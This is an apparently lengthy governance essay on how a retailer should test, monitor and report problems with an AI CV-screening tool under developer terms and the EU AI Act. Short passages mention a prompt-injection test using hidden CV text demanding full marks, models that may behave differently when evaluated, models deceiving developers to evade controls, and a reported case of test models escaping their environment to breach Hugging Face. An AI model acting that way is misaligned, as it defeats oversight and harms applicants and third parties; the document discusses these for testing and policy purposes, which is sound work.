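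Neither mode would address the retailer's main problem, unfairly low scores, because these contain no profanity. Cohere does recognise a related fault, that a model can harm applicants with non-English CVs by refusing to summarise theirs more often than English ones. But Cohere leaves customers to monitor private installations, and a retailer with no one to run tests would gain little from being free to design them.

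G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a stricter process. At G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, one committee must approve sensitive and high-risk uses before deployment. Another reviews the AI systems that G42's companies build or buy, and can ask for more safeguards or, in extreme cases, halt a project. For work with outside partners, G42 uses procurement checklists and "flow-down requirements", which are obligations that one company passes to the next by contract.

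Because the checklists are for procurement, they apply mainly to G42's suppliers. G42 is using its leverage as a customer here, rather than acting as a developer that tells its customers how to assess their own work. The report is also G42's account of itself, and some of the 23 initiatives in its policy were only scheduled when the report came out.

The retailer could borrow the idea by making the software firm complete a checklist before it buys the screening tool. The checklist would include questions only the AI company can answer, such as how often the model leaves qualifications out of summaries. One retailer may not be able to get these answers, but a large chain or a group of retailers might.

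Where outside audits exist, they mostly examine someone other than the customer. Cohere, for instance, has independent specialists try to break into its significant new models before deployment. When an employer needs an independent audit of its hiring tool, the requirement usually comes from a law, such as New York City's, rather than from a developer.

### Should developers demand more?

A developer could go further and refuse to supply any business that will not adopt an assessment framework. The best argument for this is that developers can change their conditions faster than governments can make rules. The EU took years to agree on rules for hiring tools and then postponed them, whereas Anthropic changed its conditions in five weeks for customers in every country where it sells.

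The people at risk also have no say in the contract. The retailer saves time and the software firm earns a fee, but an applicant may lose the chance of a job if a summary omits their diploma. Neither company loses anything from a faulty summary unless an applicant finds out and complains. If the developer required an assessment before granting access, both companies would have a reason to look for such faults.

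The faulty summaries don't harm the developer either, and it earns money from every CV the tool processes. It has much more reason to prevent a cyberattack that investigators could trace to its model than a few hundred unfair rejections at a shop. This probably helps explain why the strictest conditions concern security work.

A common worry is that companies will treat compulsory assessments as paperwork. A manager can copy last year's answers and change nothing. Contracts can discourage this by penalizing false statements, as OpenAI's terms do. Developers could also ask for evidence that is hard to produce without doing the assessment, such as how often recruiters overruled the score in the last quarter. Someone at the developer still has to read the answers, and a developer with thousands of business customers could read only a sample or concentrate on the riskiest uses.

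Critics can also object that developers would use these conditions to shift liability. OpenAI's indemnity is fairly easy to defend because it covers breaches of the access terms, and the customer controls who holds the keys. Anthropic's rule on review is more troubling because it makes the recruiter responsible for the accuracy of a decision that may rest on a faulty summary, even if the fault lies in a model the recruiter cannot inspect. A fairer condition would keep the recruiter responsible for reviewing the CV and the developer responsible for known faults in the model.

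Market power is another concern. If a few companies supply the best models, their conditions become rules for employers around the world, though nobody elected those companies. OpenAI can add requirements to its security programme at its sole discretion, and Anthropic can restrict a customer on suspicion. A defender of the developers would reply that their policies are public and that customers can go elsewhere. But the more easily customers can leave, the less a developer can achieve by setting conditions. Legislation would avoid much of this problem, but it takes longer.

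Small firms would bear the highest relative cost. If an assessment costs €20,000, a software firm with 1,000 customers could recover that by charging each of them €20, but a firm with ten customers would have to charge each €2,000. The burden could drive careful small firms out of the market and leave large, careless ones in it. Developers could reduce it by asking for less where the stakes are lower, as Anthropic does when it waives human review for certain favourable decisions. Many small hospitals, schools and water utilities lack the capacity to operate such models themselves, so OpenAI plans to reach them through trusted intermediaries, such as security companies.

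It would also help if developers required an assessment but let customers choose the method. A town council in the EU that has to assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights could then send the developer the same document. A compulsory framework written by the developer would be harder to justify, because the developer knows little about how each customer uses the tool. For most uses, a short list of safeguards that someone can check seems better.

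### Where the developer's leverage ends

Conditions of access work only if the developer can withhold access. A developer that publishes its model's weights can include a usage policy in the licence, and can in principle sue a company that breaks it, but it can't take back a copy someone has already downloaded. A software firm that didn't want to comply with Anthropic's rule on human review could build its hiring tool on a model with published weights.

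It could also switch to another supplier. Many models can summarise a CV, so if one developer demanded a €20,000 assessment and a competitor asked only for a click, some firms would choose the competitor. They would have to test the tool again, but that might well cost less than the assessment. Developers have more leverage over capabilities that few models have, such as advanced hacking, although OpenAI expects even these to spread as competitors adapt and open alternatives improve. Developers could prevent such switching by agreeing on common conditions, but an agreement among the main suppliers could raise problems under competition law.

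A very large customer can also contest a developer's terms, as the US Department of Defense did with Anthropic in 2026. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with defence contractors as well. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours.

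Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Later rulings may have changed the outcome in either case.

The dispute supports both sides of the argument about leverage. Anthropic kept its two restrictions even though doing so harmed it considerably, so a usage policy can be more than a formality. But its refusal could not stop the department from turning to another supplier, and the government could punish the company in ways that no retailer could.

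Anthropic's current policy still bans developing weapons and tracking people without their consent. It also allows Anthropic to agree on different restrictions with certain government customers if Anthropic judges the contract's restrictions and safeguards adequate. The policy has no such exception for private companies, so a retailer that found the human review rule too expensive would have to comply or find another model.

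## Testing a deployment before launch and watching it in use

Developers rarely ask ordinary customers for an assessment, so the retailer has to design its own. Mostly, this means having recruiters compare the tool's summaries and scores with the original CVs before launch. If they check 300 applications and find no serious error, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 1 per cent. But a rate just under 1 per cent would still mean nearly 200 serious errors in a month with 20,000 applications, so the recruiters have to repeat the check at regular intervals after launch.

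### The assessment, step by step

The retailer starts by writing down what it will use the tool for and whom the tool could harm. Piorkowski and colleagues point out that a low rate of false summaries may hardly matter for someone who wants the gist of a film review, but matters a great deal for a legal contract. "Recruitment" is too broad a description to test, whereas "ranking applications for shop and warehouse jobs, for recruiters who read from the highest score down" makes clear that a low score can end an application before anyone reads it. The tool could harm applicants by underrating them, and a warehouse worker could be injured if it wrongly credits a new colleague with a forklift licence.

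A company can only assess the tools it knows about. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, Sharma, a consultant who has assessed about a dozen organisations, describes asking staff to name every AI system in use. They name three or four, and then the personnel department mentions a screening tool on trial. This evidence is anecdotal, but any company can repeat the exercise in an afternoon.

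The retailer then reads the software firm's instructions and whatever the AI company publishes about the model. It should look for the version the developer tested, the languages and types of document the tests included, and any known weaknesses. It should also ask the software firm about anything the documents don't cover, such as whether anyone tried the model on photographed CVs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft templates for public AI documentation in July 2026. If developers adopt them, models should become easier to compare.

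Next comes a list of possible failures, each with a way to test for it.

| Failure | Who loses | How the retailer can test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The summary leaves out a qualification | The applicant, who gets a lower score | Compare the summary with the full CV |
| The summary invents a qualification | Other applicants, and perhaps future colleagues | Compare the summary with the full CV |
| The score drops because a diploma is foreign | Everyone with a foreign diploma | Score two copies of a CV that differ only in the diploma's country |
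| Hidden text in a CV tells the model to give full marks | Honest applicants, who fall down the list | Add such text to a weak CV and see whether its score rises |
| The tool misreads a photographed CV | Applicants without a computer | Score the same CV as a typed file and as a photo |

The retailer tests the tool on its own past applications. It uses a random sample to measure how often the tool fails in ordinary use, and a set of difficult CVs to find where it fails. Mixing the two would make the error rate look worse than it is. A recruiter should read each CV and note what a correct summary has to contain before seeing the tool's version, since a missing diploma is easy to overlook in a fluent summary. The retailer should run some CVs through the tool several times, because a model can give different answers to the same input. In part of the test, recruiters should work at their normal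 speed to show whether they still open the CV, since an omission does much less damage if they do.

The retailer has to set the pass mark before it sees the results. Otherwise a manager who has already paid for the tool can declare any result good enough. The retailer also has to define a serious error, which here is a mistake in the summary or score that could change whether the applicant gets an interview. The pass mark could be, for example, no serious errors in 300 random applications, with a separate limit on how far the scores of two otherwise identical CVs may differ.

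After the tests, the retailer can launch the tool, launch part of it, postpone it or drop it. If the summaries pass but the scores fail, it could use only the summaries and leave the applications in order of arrival. The person who decides should not have a savings target that depends on the launch.

Finally, the retailer records the versions of the model and the instructions, the test cases, the results, the remaining risks and the name of whoever approved the launch. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers document which safeguards they considered and why they chose the ones they did, and a deployer would benefit from doing the same. A supplier's certificates cannot replace the launch record, as Sharma stresses, because they don't cover how the retailer's own recruiters use the tool.

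### What the NIST and ISO frameworks add

A company can start from NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The framework's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions: "govern" (set policies and assign responsibility), "map" (understand the use), "measure" (test and monitor) and "manage" (decide and respond).

The framework is most useful for the things a busy retailer would probably forget. NIST asks organisations to document the risks they cannot measure as well as those they can. One such risk is that the retailer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. NIST also asks that regular assessments include people who did not build the system, and that somebody be responsible for switching it off if it goes wrong. Applicants should be able to report problems and appeal. The retailer should also consider alternatives without AI, which here might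 mean hiring two more recruiters for the busy season.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), covers policies and procedures for managing AI across a whole company "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications." Top management must assign responsibilities and provide resources. The company must set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, record what it did about them, and list the controls it chose, with its reasons for including or excluding each. The standard became a European standard in March 2026, though that alone does not prove that a company complies with the AI Act.

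A companion standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), is closer to what the retailer needs. Its final draft sets out a process that covers scope, responsibilities, thresholds, analysis, approval and review, in that order, and includes an example template. ISO/IEC intends it for organisations that only use AI systems as well as those that build them.

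None of these documents sets an acceptable error rate for the retailer. NIST says that its actions "do not constitute a checklist", and ISO/IEC avoids specific guidance on management processes in 42001. A retailer that accepts one serious error in 1,000 applications and a retailer that accepts one in 20 could both follow the frameworks faithfully. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore evidence about how a company manages AI, but only weak evidence that its hiring tool works.

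This freedom is reasonable because no single number would suit both a hiring tool and a program that suggests names for paint colours. But it also lets the retailer decide how much harm to other people it will tolerate. NIST suggests consulting affected communities, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so the retailer also decides whether to consult them. The retailer could partly correct for this by showing the pass mark to its workers' representatives before the test.

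More specific help may be coming. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), a draft from August, describes a four-stage method for organisations to design their own tests, where TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. In December, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the 2023 framework, called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI means "super intelligence". A company that starts now should check which version is current.

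### Why a developer's results may not carry over

An AI company's average test results depend on which cases it included, so they may not reflect how its model will perform in a particular deployment, though relying on them would be much cheaper than running new tests.

Suppose the model leaves a qualification out of 0.3 per cent of typed CVs and 4.3 per cent of photographed ones. The AI company tests it on a collection in which 5 per cent of the CVs are photographs, and reports an error rate of 0.5 per cent. The retailer's applicants often use their phones, so 25 per cent of the CVs it receives are photographs, and the model's error rate there will be 1.3 per cent. Over 60,000 applications a year, that means 780 faulty summaries instead of the 300 the retailer would expect from the reported rate, even though that rate was correct for the company's test collection.

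The software firm's instructions can change the results too. If the firm tells the model to summarize a career in three lines, for example, the model will leave more out. And the AI company probably counted errors in the model's answers, whereas the retailer cares about which applicants get an interview.

Recent evidence suggests that such gaps are common. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It concludes that models do not always perform in real use as tests predicted, even after very thorough testing. Most testing before release happens in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. In some cases, researchers have also found that models can tell when they are being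 evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently during tests.

This evidence gives the retailer a good reason to run its own test, but it is qualitative, so the retailer can't use it to correct the developer's 0.5 per cent figure for its own applicants.

Deployers can still save work by using a developer's results. Piorkowski and colleagues note that a model's own risks stay largely the same from one use to the next, so a company can reuse what it knows about the model and focus on the new use. If the AI company has shown that its model reads Polish badly, the retailer does not need to find this out again.

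### What 300 clean results prove

If the retailer's recruiters check 300 randomly chosen applications and find no serious error, the tool has met the pass mark, but it could still make serious errors on other applications.

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that one application is free of serious errors is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 300 are is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. At an error rate of 1 per cent, this is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 4.9 per cent, so a tool with an error rate of 1 per cent or more would produce a clean sample less than one time in 20. A clean sample therefore gives 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent (more precisely, 0.99 per cent). The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing three by the number of clean cases.

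About 20,000 of the retailer's 60,000 applications arrive in October, when it hires for Christmas. An error rate just under 1 per cent would mean almost 200 serious errors that month. The real number could be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot establish that. At the 0.5 per cent error rate the AI company reported, a tool would make about 100 errors in October and have a 22 per cent chance of passing the test without any.

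| Applications checked, with no serious error | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) | Possible errors in 20,000 applications | Reading time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1,900 | 1.5 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 200 | 15 hours |
| 600 | 0.5% | 100 | 30 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 150 hours |

Fifteen hours of reading is a modest effort for ruling out a really bad tool. If photographed CVs had pushed the error rate up to 1.3 per cent, as in the earlier example, the sample would have had a 98 per cent chance of containing at least one serious error. But cutting the limit to a tenth takes ten times as much reading.

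The test shows much less about small groups of applicants. If 30 of the 300 applications came from people with foreign work histories, the test would show only that the error rate for them is below 9.5 per cent. To be as sure about this group as about applicants in general, the retailer needs to test 300 applications from this group.

The calculation also assumes that the sample is random and that the recruiters notice every error. If they notice only half, the upper limit doubles to about 2 per cent.

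One serious error in the sample would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent, and the tool would fail. If the retailer then tests the same tool on another 300 applications, it may pass by luck. A tool with a true error rate of 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing a single test, but a 14 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. If the software firm corrects the fault, it makes sense to test again, but with new applications, because the firm may have adjusted the tool to the old ones.

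### Monitoring the tool after launch

The launch test covers one version of the tool and one season's applicants, and either can change. Even if the software stays the same, errors can become more frequent because different people apply, such as students in early summer. Specialists call such changes "drift". The AI Act will require the retailer to monitor the tool in any case.

To monitor the deployment, the retailer first needs logs that record the model version, the summary, the score, the recruiter's decision and the date for each application. In the screening case, three different companies may hold these records, and Rao and colleagues list scattered logs among the main obstacles to monitoring. A common reference number for each application would let the retailer match these records. Someone also has to know how to retrieve them. Sharma finds that most medium-sized companies have a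 policy on keeping records, but often cannot show that it covers their AI systems.

Logs record what the tool did, but not whether it was right, so recruiters also have to review a random sample of applications. Reviewing two hundred a month would take about ten hours. The sample must include applications with low scores, because a recruiter who checks only the top forty will never find a strong applicant ranked 212th. The retailer could also interview a few low-ranked applicants, chosen at random, to find out whether they deserved their scores. These interviews are awkward and take time, but without them the retailer learns only how well the people it hired perform.

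Complaints can reveal faults nobody thought of, but they are a poor measure of how often faults occur. Most applicants never see their summary. Rao and colleagues also cite research that found people may not report problems if reporting is a burden or they don't know they can. A month without complaints therefore proves very little. The retailer can make reports more likely by putting a contact address and one plain sentence about the tool in every rejection email.

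Recruiters see far more cases than any applicant does, so the tool should let them override a score with one click and choose a reason, such as "missing qualification". A sudden rise in overrides after an update is a warning sign. A fall to zero may also be one, because it can mean recruiters have stopped reading the CVs.

The retailer should also compare groups of applicants. A difference in average scores is hard to interpret, since one group may have more experience in shops. A difference in error rates is better evidence, because overlooking an applicant's diploma is a mistake whichever group the applicant belongs to. The retailer should check a larger proportion of applicants from small groups, or the comparison will rest on too few cases.

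Whenever the software firm changes the model or the instructions, the retailer should run a fixed set of CVs through the tool again and compare the new results with the old ones. It should add some new CVs each time, in case the firm has adjusted the tool to the fixed set.

It also helps to decide in advance what to do about each result. Some workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that it was unclear what to do after detecting an anomaly, and Sharma reports that people often go quiet when asked when their company would suspend a system. The retailer could write its rules on one page. For example, it might look more closely after two serious errors of the same kind, and turn off the scores if there is evidence that the tool systematically underrates one group.

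### A borderline signal after an update

Suppose the retailer's recruiters check 400 applications from people with foreign work histories and find 4 serious errors. The software firm then moves the tool to a new version of the model. The recruiters find 12 serious errors in the next 400 such applications. The error rate appears to have tripled, from 1 to 3 per cent, but the numbers are small and the increase could be partly due to chance.

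Fisher's exact test is a standard way to check this. It takes the 16 errors in the 800 applications as given and assumes that the update made no difference. Under that assumption, each error was equally likely to occur before or after the update, and the probability that 12 or more of the 16 would occur after it is 3.7 per cent. If the retailer also counts equally lopsided results in the other direction, as researchers usually do, the probability is 7.4 per cent.

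A quicker method uses the bell curve. The two rates differ by 0.02, and the overall error rate is 16 in 800, which is also 0.02. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance, is therefore √(0.02 × 0.98 × (1/400 + 1/400)), or about 0.0099. The observed difference is 2.02 times the standard error. By this method, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 4.3 per cent of the time.

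By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if this probability is below 5 per cent. The approximate test gives a probability just below that threshold, and Fisher's exact test gives one above it. The exact test is safer here because the bell curve is only a rough fit with 16 errors, although Fisher's test tends to be overcautious. The result is borderline under both tests, and the data are compatible with anything from almost no increase to one of nearly four percentage points.

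Differences that appear after an update may not be caused by it. A retailer that compares ten groups after every update has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm at the 5 per cent significance level, if the comparisons are independent. The second batch of applicants may also have had more complicated careers than the first. Recruiters who know about the update may look harder for problems, so the retailer should hide from them which version they are using.

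The retailer should report the signal anyway. If 2,000 more people with foreign work histories apply that season, a true rise of two percentage points would mean 40 more faulty results. Even if the retailer thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that the rise is real, it should expect 20. The retailer can write a report in a few hours, but waiting for proof would take longer because a study with an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a rise would need about 770 applications from each version, nearly twice as many as the retailer has checked.

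The report may also lead to proof, because the software firm or the AI company can run further tests and look for the same error elsewhere. Developers who receive hundreds of weak signals may overlook the strong ones, but that is a reason to send the figures and call the result a suspicion rather than to keep quiet. A company needs much less evidence to ask a question than to blame the model or cancel a contract. In the meantime, the retailer can have a recruiter read these applicants' CVs in full.

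If the old version is still available, running the same 400 CVs through both versions is a faster way to settle the matter. Suppose the old version gets 4 wrong and the new one 12, as before, including 3 CVs that both get wrong. This leaves 1 CV that only the old version got wrong and 9 that only the new one did. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only 2.1 per cent of the time. The totals have not changed, but the evidence is stronger because differences between applicants can no longer explain the result.

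### How these checks usually fail

Many tests rely on cases that are too easy. A supplier will demonstrate the tool on tidy CVs, and a retailer in a hurry may test it on the CVs of its current staff, because those are already on file. But current staff all got through the old hiring process, so unusual careers may well be rare among them. Experts at the NIST workshops called this problem the "streetlight effect", after the man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because the light is better there.

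Other companies have no baseline. Twelve errors in 400 applications would have meant little to the retailer if it had not already counted 4. It also needs to know how well its recruiters did without the tool. If they overlooked something serious in 2 per cent of applications, a tool that does so in 1 per cent is an improvement, though its errors may affect different applicants. The retailer should measure this before launch, because afterwards hardly any recruiters will still be working without the scores.

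Updates can also go unnoticed. If a software firm requests a model by a general name that always leads to the latest version, the model can change without the firm doing anything. Participants in the NIST workshops said it was difficult to keep up with suppliers' rapid releases. The retailer should ask the firm to use a fixed version and to give notice before changing it. If the firm refuses, the retailer could run the same 50 CVs through the tool every Monday, which would at least reveal large changes.

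The hardest failure to notice is a reviewer who approves everything, because the records will look perfect. After hundreds of correct summaries, people stop expecting a wrong one, which psychologists call automation bias. Rao and colleagues cite a related worry, that human reviewers may not be able to keep up with the speed and complexity of AI systems. If 1 per cent of results contain a serious error, a careful recruiter should find about ten in every 1,000, so a recruiter who finds none is almost certainly not checking the results.

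The retailer can test its reviewers by planting errors. It could add 20 faulty summaries to the monthly sample, each omitting a qualification that is in the CV, and remove them before they affect a real applicant. If the reviewers catch only 12, they are missing about 40 per cent of such errors, and the 400 applications in which they found 4 errors probably contained about 7.

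## Deciding which problems to report, to whom and by when

From 2 December 2027, the retailer will have to alert the authorities if it has reason to think its screening tool presents a risk, or if the tool has caused a serious incident. The 12 serious errors its recruiters found in 400 applications after the update could lead to either report, depending on what happened to the applicants.

The AI Act requires the retailer to inform the tool's provider, the software firm. It does not require the retailer to send either report to the AI company that trained the model. That company has its own reporting duties, but lawmakers wrote them mainly for events such as deaths and cyberattacks.

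### Risks and serious incidents

Both of the retailer's duties are in Article 26(5), which the European Commission's *Article 26* page reproduces. If the retailer has reason to think that using the tool according to its instructions may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the tool. It must also inform the software firm (or the distributor) and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, without undue delay.

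A problem can count as a risk before it has harmed anyone, but a trivial chance of harm is not enough. Article 79 takes its definition of risk from EU product safety law, under which a product presents a risk if it could do more harm than is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose (Springlex, 2024). A hiring tool that regularly leaves out foreign diplomas would probably qualify, but a single missing diploma hardly would, because every hiring tool makes some mistakes.

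A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

When the retailer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the software firm, and then the authority and any importer or distributor. For smaller problems, it only has to pass relevant information to the software firm, and the Act sets no deadline.

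Article 26(5) requires the retailer to stop using the tool when reporting a risk, but not when reporting a serious incident. But a serious incident is nearly always evidence of a continuing risk, so the retailer should stop in both cases. Turning off the scores and keeping the summaries may not be enough, because the Act refers to suspending the system.

This gives the retailer a reason not to check the tool too closely. If it suspends the tool in October, its recruiters will have to read 20,000 applications without it, which takes 1,000 hours at three minutes each. The Act doesn't require deployers to test for bias, so a retailer that never compares error rates between groups has no evidence of a risk and can keep using the tool.

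The duty to report a risk also depends on the retailer having followed the instructions. If the instructions require recruiters to open every CV and the recruiters don't, the retailer has to correct its own practice but may have no risk to report.

### The deadlines in Article 73

Article 73 requires the software firm to report a serious incident to the authority of each member state where it occurred. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) has the full text. The firm must report as soon as it establishes that the tool caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The latest dates, counted from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, are:

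| Type of serious incident | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Any other, including discrimination | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms the shared interests of people in several member states. If the tool rejected applicants unlawfully in France, Spain and Poland at the same time, the firm might have two days instead of 15. A retailer with shops in only one country could not tell which deadline applied.

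The firm may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the tool in a way that could obscure the cause of the problem. Switching back to the old version of the model might obscure the cause, so the firm should first save the logs and settings and inform the authorities.

The 2026 amendment did not change Article 73 but added an exception, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If the AI company had built the hiring tool as well as the model, it would generally report to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. The retailer would probably still inform its national authority, because the AI Office's exclusive powers cover a deployer only when the deployer and the provider belong to the same company.

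A deployer that breaks Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

### The Commission's draft guidance

The Act does not define "immediately", but the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (September 2025) interprets it as within 24 hours. Under the draft, if the software firm doesn't answer within 24 hours, the retailer takes over the firm's duties under Article 73, as far as they can apply to a deployer.

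These time limits are not final. The Act required the Commission to issue the guidance by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments until 7 November 2025. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026. The Commission's later proposal to amend the Act, available on IPEX, a database of EU parliamentary documents, still listed the guidance as in preparation. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version since, but a company should check before relying on the draft.

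Twenty-four hours is enough time for the retailer to email the firm about an incident it has already identified, but a short time to wait for an answer. A retailer that writes to a firm of 12 people on a Friday evening could be responsible for the firm's duties by Saturday night. The draft doesn't exclude weekends or specify whether an automatic reply counts as an answer.

The retailer would also struggle to carry out those duties. It can report, save its records and work out how many applicants the fault affected, but it can't inspect the software firm's instructions or the AI company's model. A better rule would transfer only the duty to report and leave the investigation with the software firm.

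### Whether discrimination counts as a serious incident

Possible discrimination is not yet a serious incident, because the definition requires an actual breach of rules that protect fundamental rights. While the retailer only suspects discrimination, it should consider whether to report a risk. Once it concludes that discrimination has occurred, it needs only a reasonable likelihood, not proof, that the tool was the cause.

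The European Commission interprets this part of the definition narrowly. It wants companies to report only breaches that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" (the Charter is the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights). Otherwise, it argues, authorities would receive reports of incidents that need no action from them. *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, concludes that one-off or minor violations are not reportable.

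Hiring tools can still meet this standard. The Commission's first example of a reportable breach is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. The draft also explains that a tool can cause such harm indirectly, for instance if it discards highly qualified candidates for either reason and the employer considers only the rest. The retailer could not excuse itself by arguing that its recruiters made the final decision.

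But the retailer's case is less clear than the Commission's example, because the retailer's tool lowers scores without excluding anyone, and a foreign diploma is not an ethnicity. EU law does ban indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral criterion puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without a good justification, so a lawyer would have to look at who the rejected applicants were.

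The retailer can't judge the scale on its own either. The Commission gives no figure for "large scale", and the 40 extra faulty results the retailer would expect from a real rise in errors may be too few to qualify. But if the fault is in the model and 50 similar retailers use the tool, there would be 2,000 extra faulty results in total.

The condition about scale appears only in the draft. The Act has no such condition for breaches of fundamental rights, and a court could decide that a smaller number is enough. A retailer that finds its tool has rejected even a few people because of their ethnicity should therefore report it. The report might take a day to write, and the authority can decide to do nothing.

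### The retailer's decision, day by day

Suppose the software firm first sold its tool in early 2028, so the exemption for older systems does not apply. The instructions allow recruiters to reject an applicant after reading only the summary and the score. The firm moves the tool to a new version of the model in September. In October, the retailer's check produces the borderline result of 12 errors in 400 applications, up from 4.

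| Date in 2028 | What the retailer learns | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 October | Errors for applicants with foreign work histories seem to have tripled | Sends the figures to the software firm as a suspicion, and has a recruiter read these applicants' CVs in full |
| Thursday 12 October | On the same 400 CVs, 9 errors occur only with the new version and 1 only with the old | Reports a risk to the firm and the authority, and stops using the tool |
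| Monday 16 October, 10:00 | Recruiters have rejected 30 qualified applicants whose foreign diplomas were missing from the summaries, and a lawyer considers this probable indirect discrimination by ethnicity | Reports a serious incident to the firm, and then to the authority |
| Tuesday 17 October, 10:00 | The firm has not answered | Takes over the firm's duties, if the final guidance matches the draft, and sends the authority an initial report under Article 73 |
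| Tuesday 31 October | | Last day for the Article 73 report, counted from 16 October |

The hardest decision comes on 12 October. On 9 October, the increase could still be due to chance or to a different mix of applicants, and few people would expect a company to shut down its hiring system over that. The comparison on the 12th removes most of that doubt. The retailer still doesn't know whether anyone has missed out on a job because of the errors, but it can report a risk without knowing that.

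The case for accepting an error rate of 3 per cent is much weaker when the extra errors fall on people who trained abroad. If the errors affected all applicants equally, a less cautious retailer could reasonably argue that the rate was acceptable, particularly if its recruiters used to make as many mistakes without the tool.

The retailer should not rely on having until 31 October, because the authority could argue that the retailer became aware of the incident on 12 October, which would make 27 October the last day. The retailer also gains little by waiting, because it can submit an incomplete report and add to it later. Once the authority receives an Article 73 report, it has seven days to take appropriate measures.

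If the firm answers on the 17th, it becomes responsible for the Article 73 report and the investigation. The retailer should ask for a copy of the report, because a reply such as "we are looking into it" may count as an answer under the draft even if nobody tells the authority anything new.

### What the AI company has to report

If the AI company's model poses systemic risk, Article 55 requires the company to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a template for these reports, and that sending one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

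Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets no deadline in days. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets more precise deadlines. The Code is voluntary, and developers can follow it to demonstrate that they comply with the Act. It also lists serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate kind of incident, which the Act's definition does not.

According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had adopted incident-reporting duties for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California has since passed SB 53, which, as enacted, requires developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control over a model, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if it could kill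 or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers, and Illinois has passed a similar law.

AI developers in the United States have no general federal duty to disclose dangerous incidents. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found that developers need not disclose a model's dangerous behaviour if it has caused no concrete harm. Some existing laws still apply, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule on cybersecurity incidents at listed companies.

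| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Developers that signed it | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
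| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large developers with over $500 million in revenue | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| US securities rules | Listed companies | Cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors | 4 business days after the company decides that the incident matters |

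None of the American rules in the table would cover the retailer's 30 rejected applicants. Even if a model made thousands of employers reject people because of their ethnicity, this would not count as a critical safety incident in California, because nobody would die or be physically injured. In the EU, the Commission lists the same fault among its examples of what a hiring tool's provider must report.

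### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI notified the EU. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

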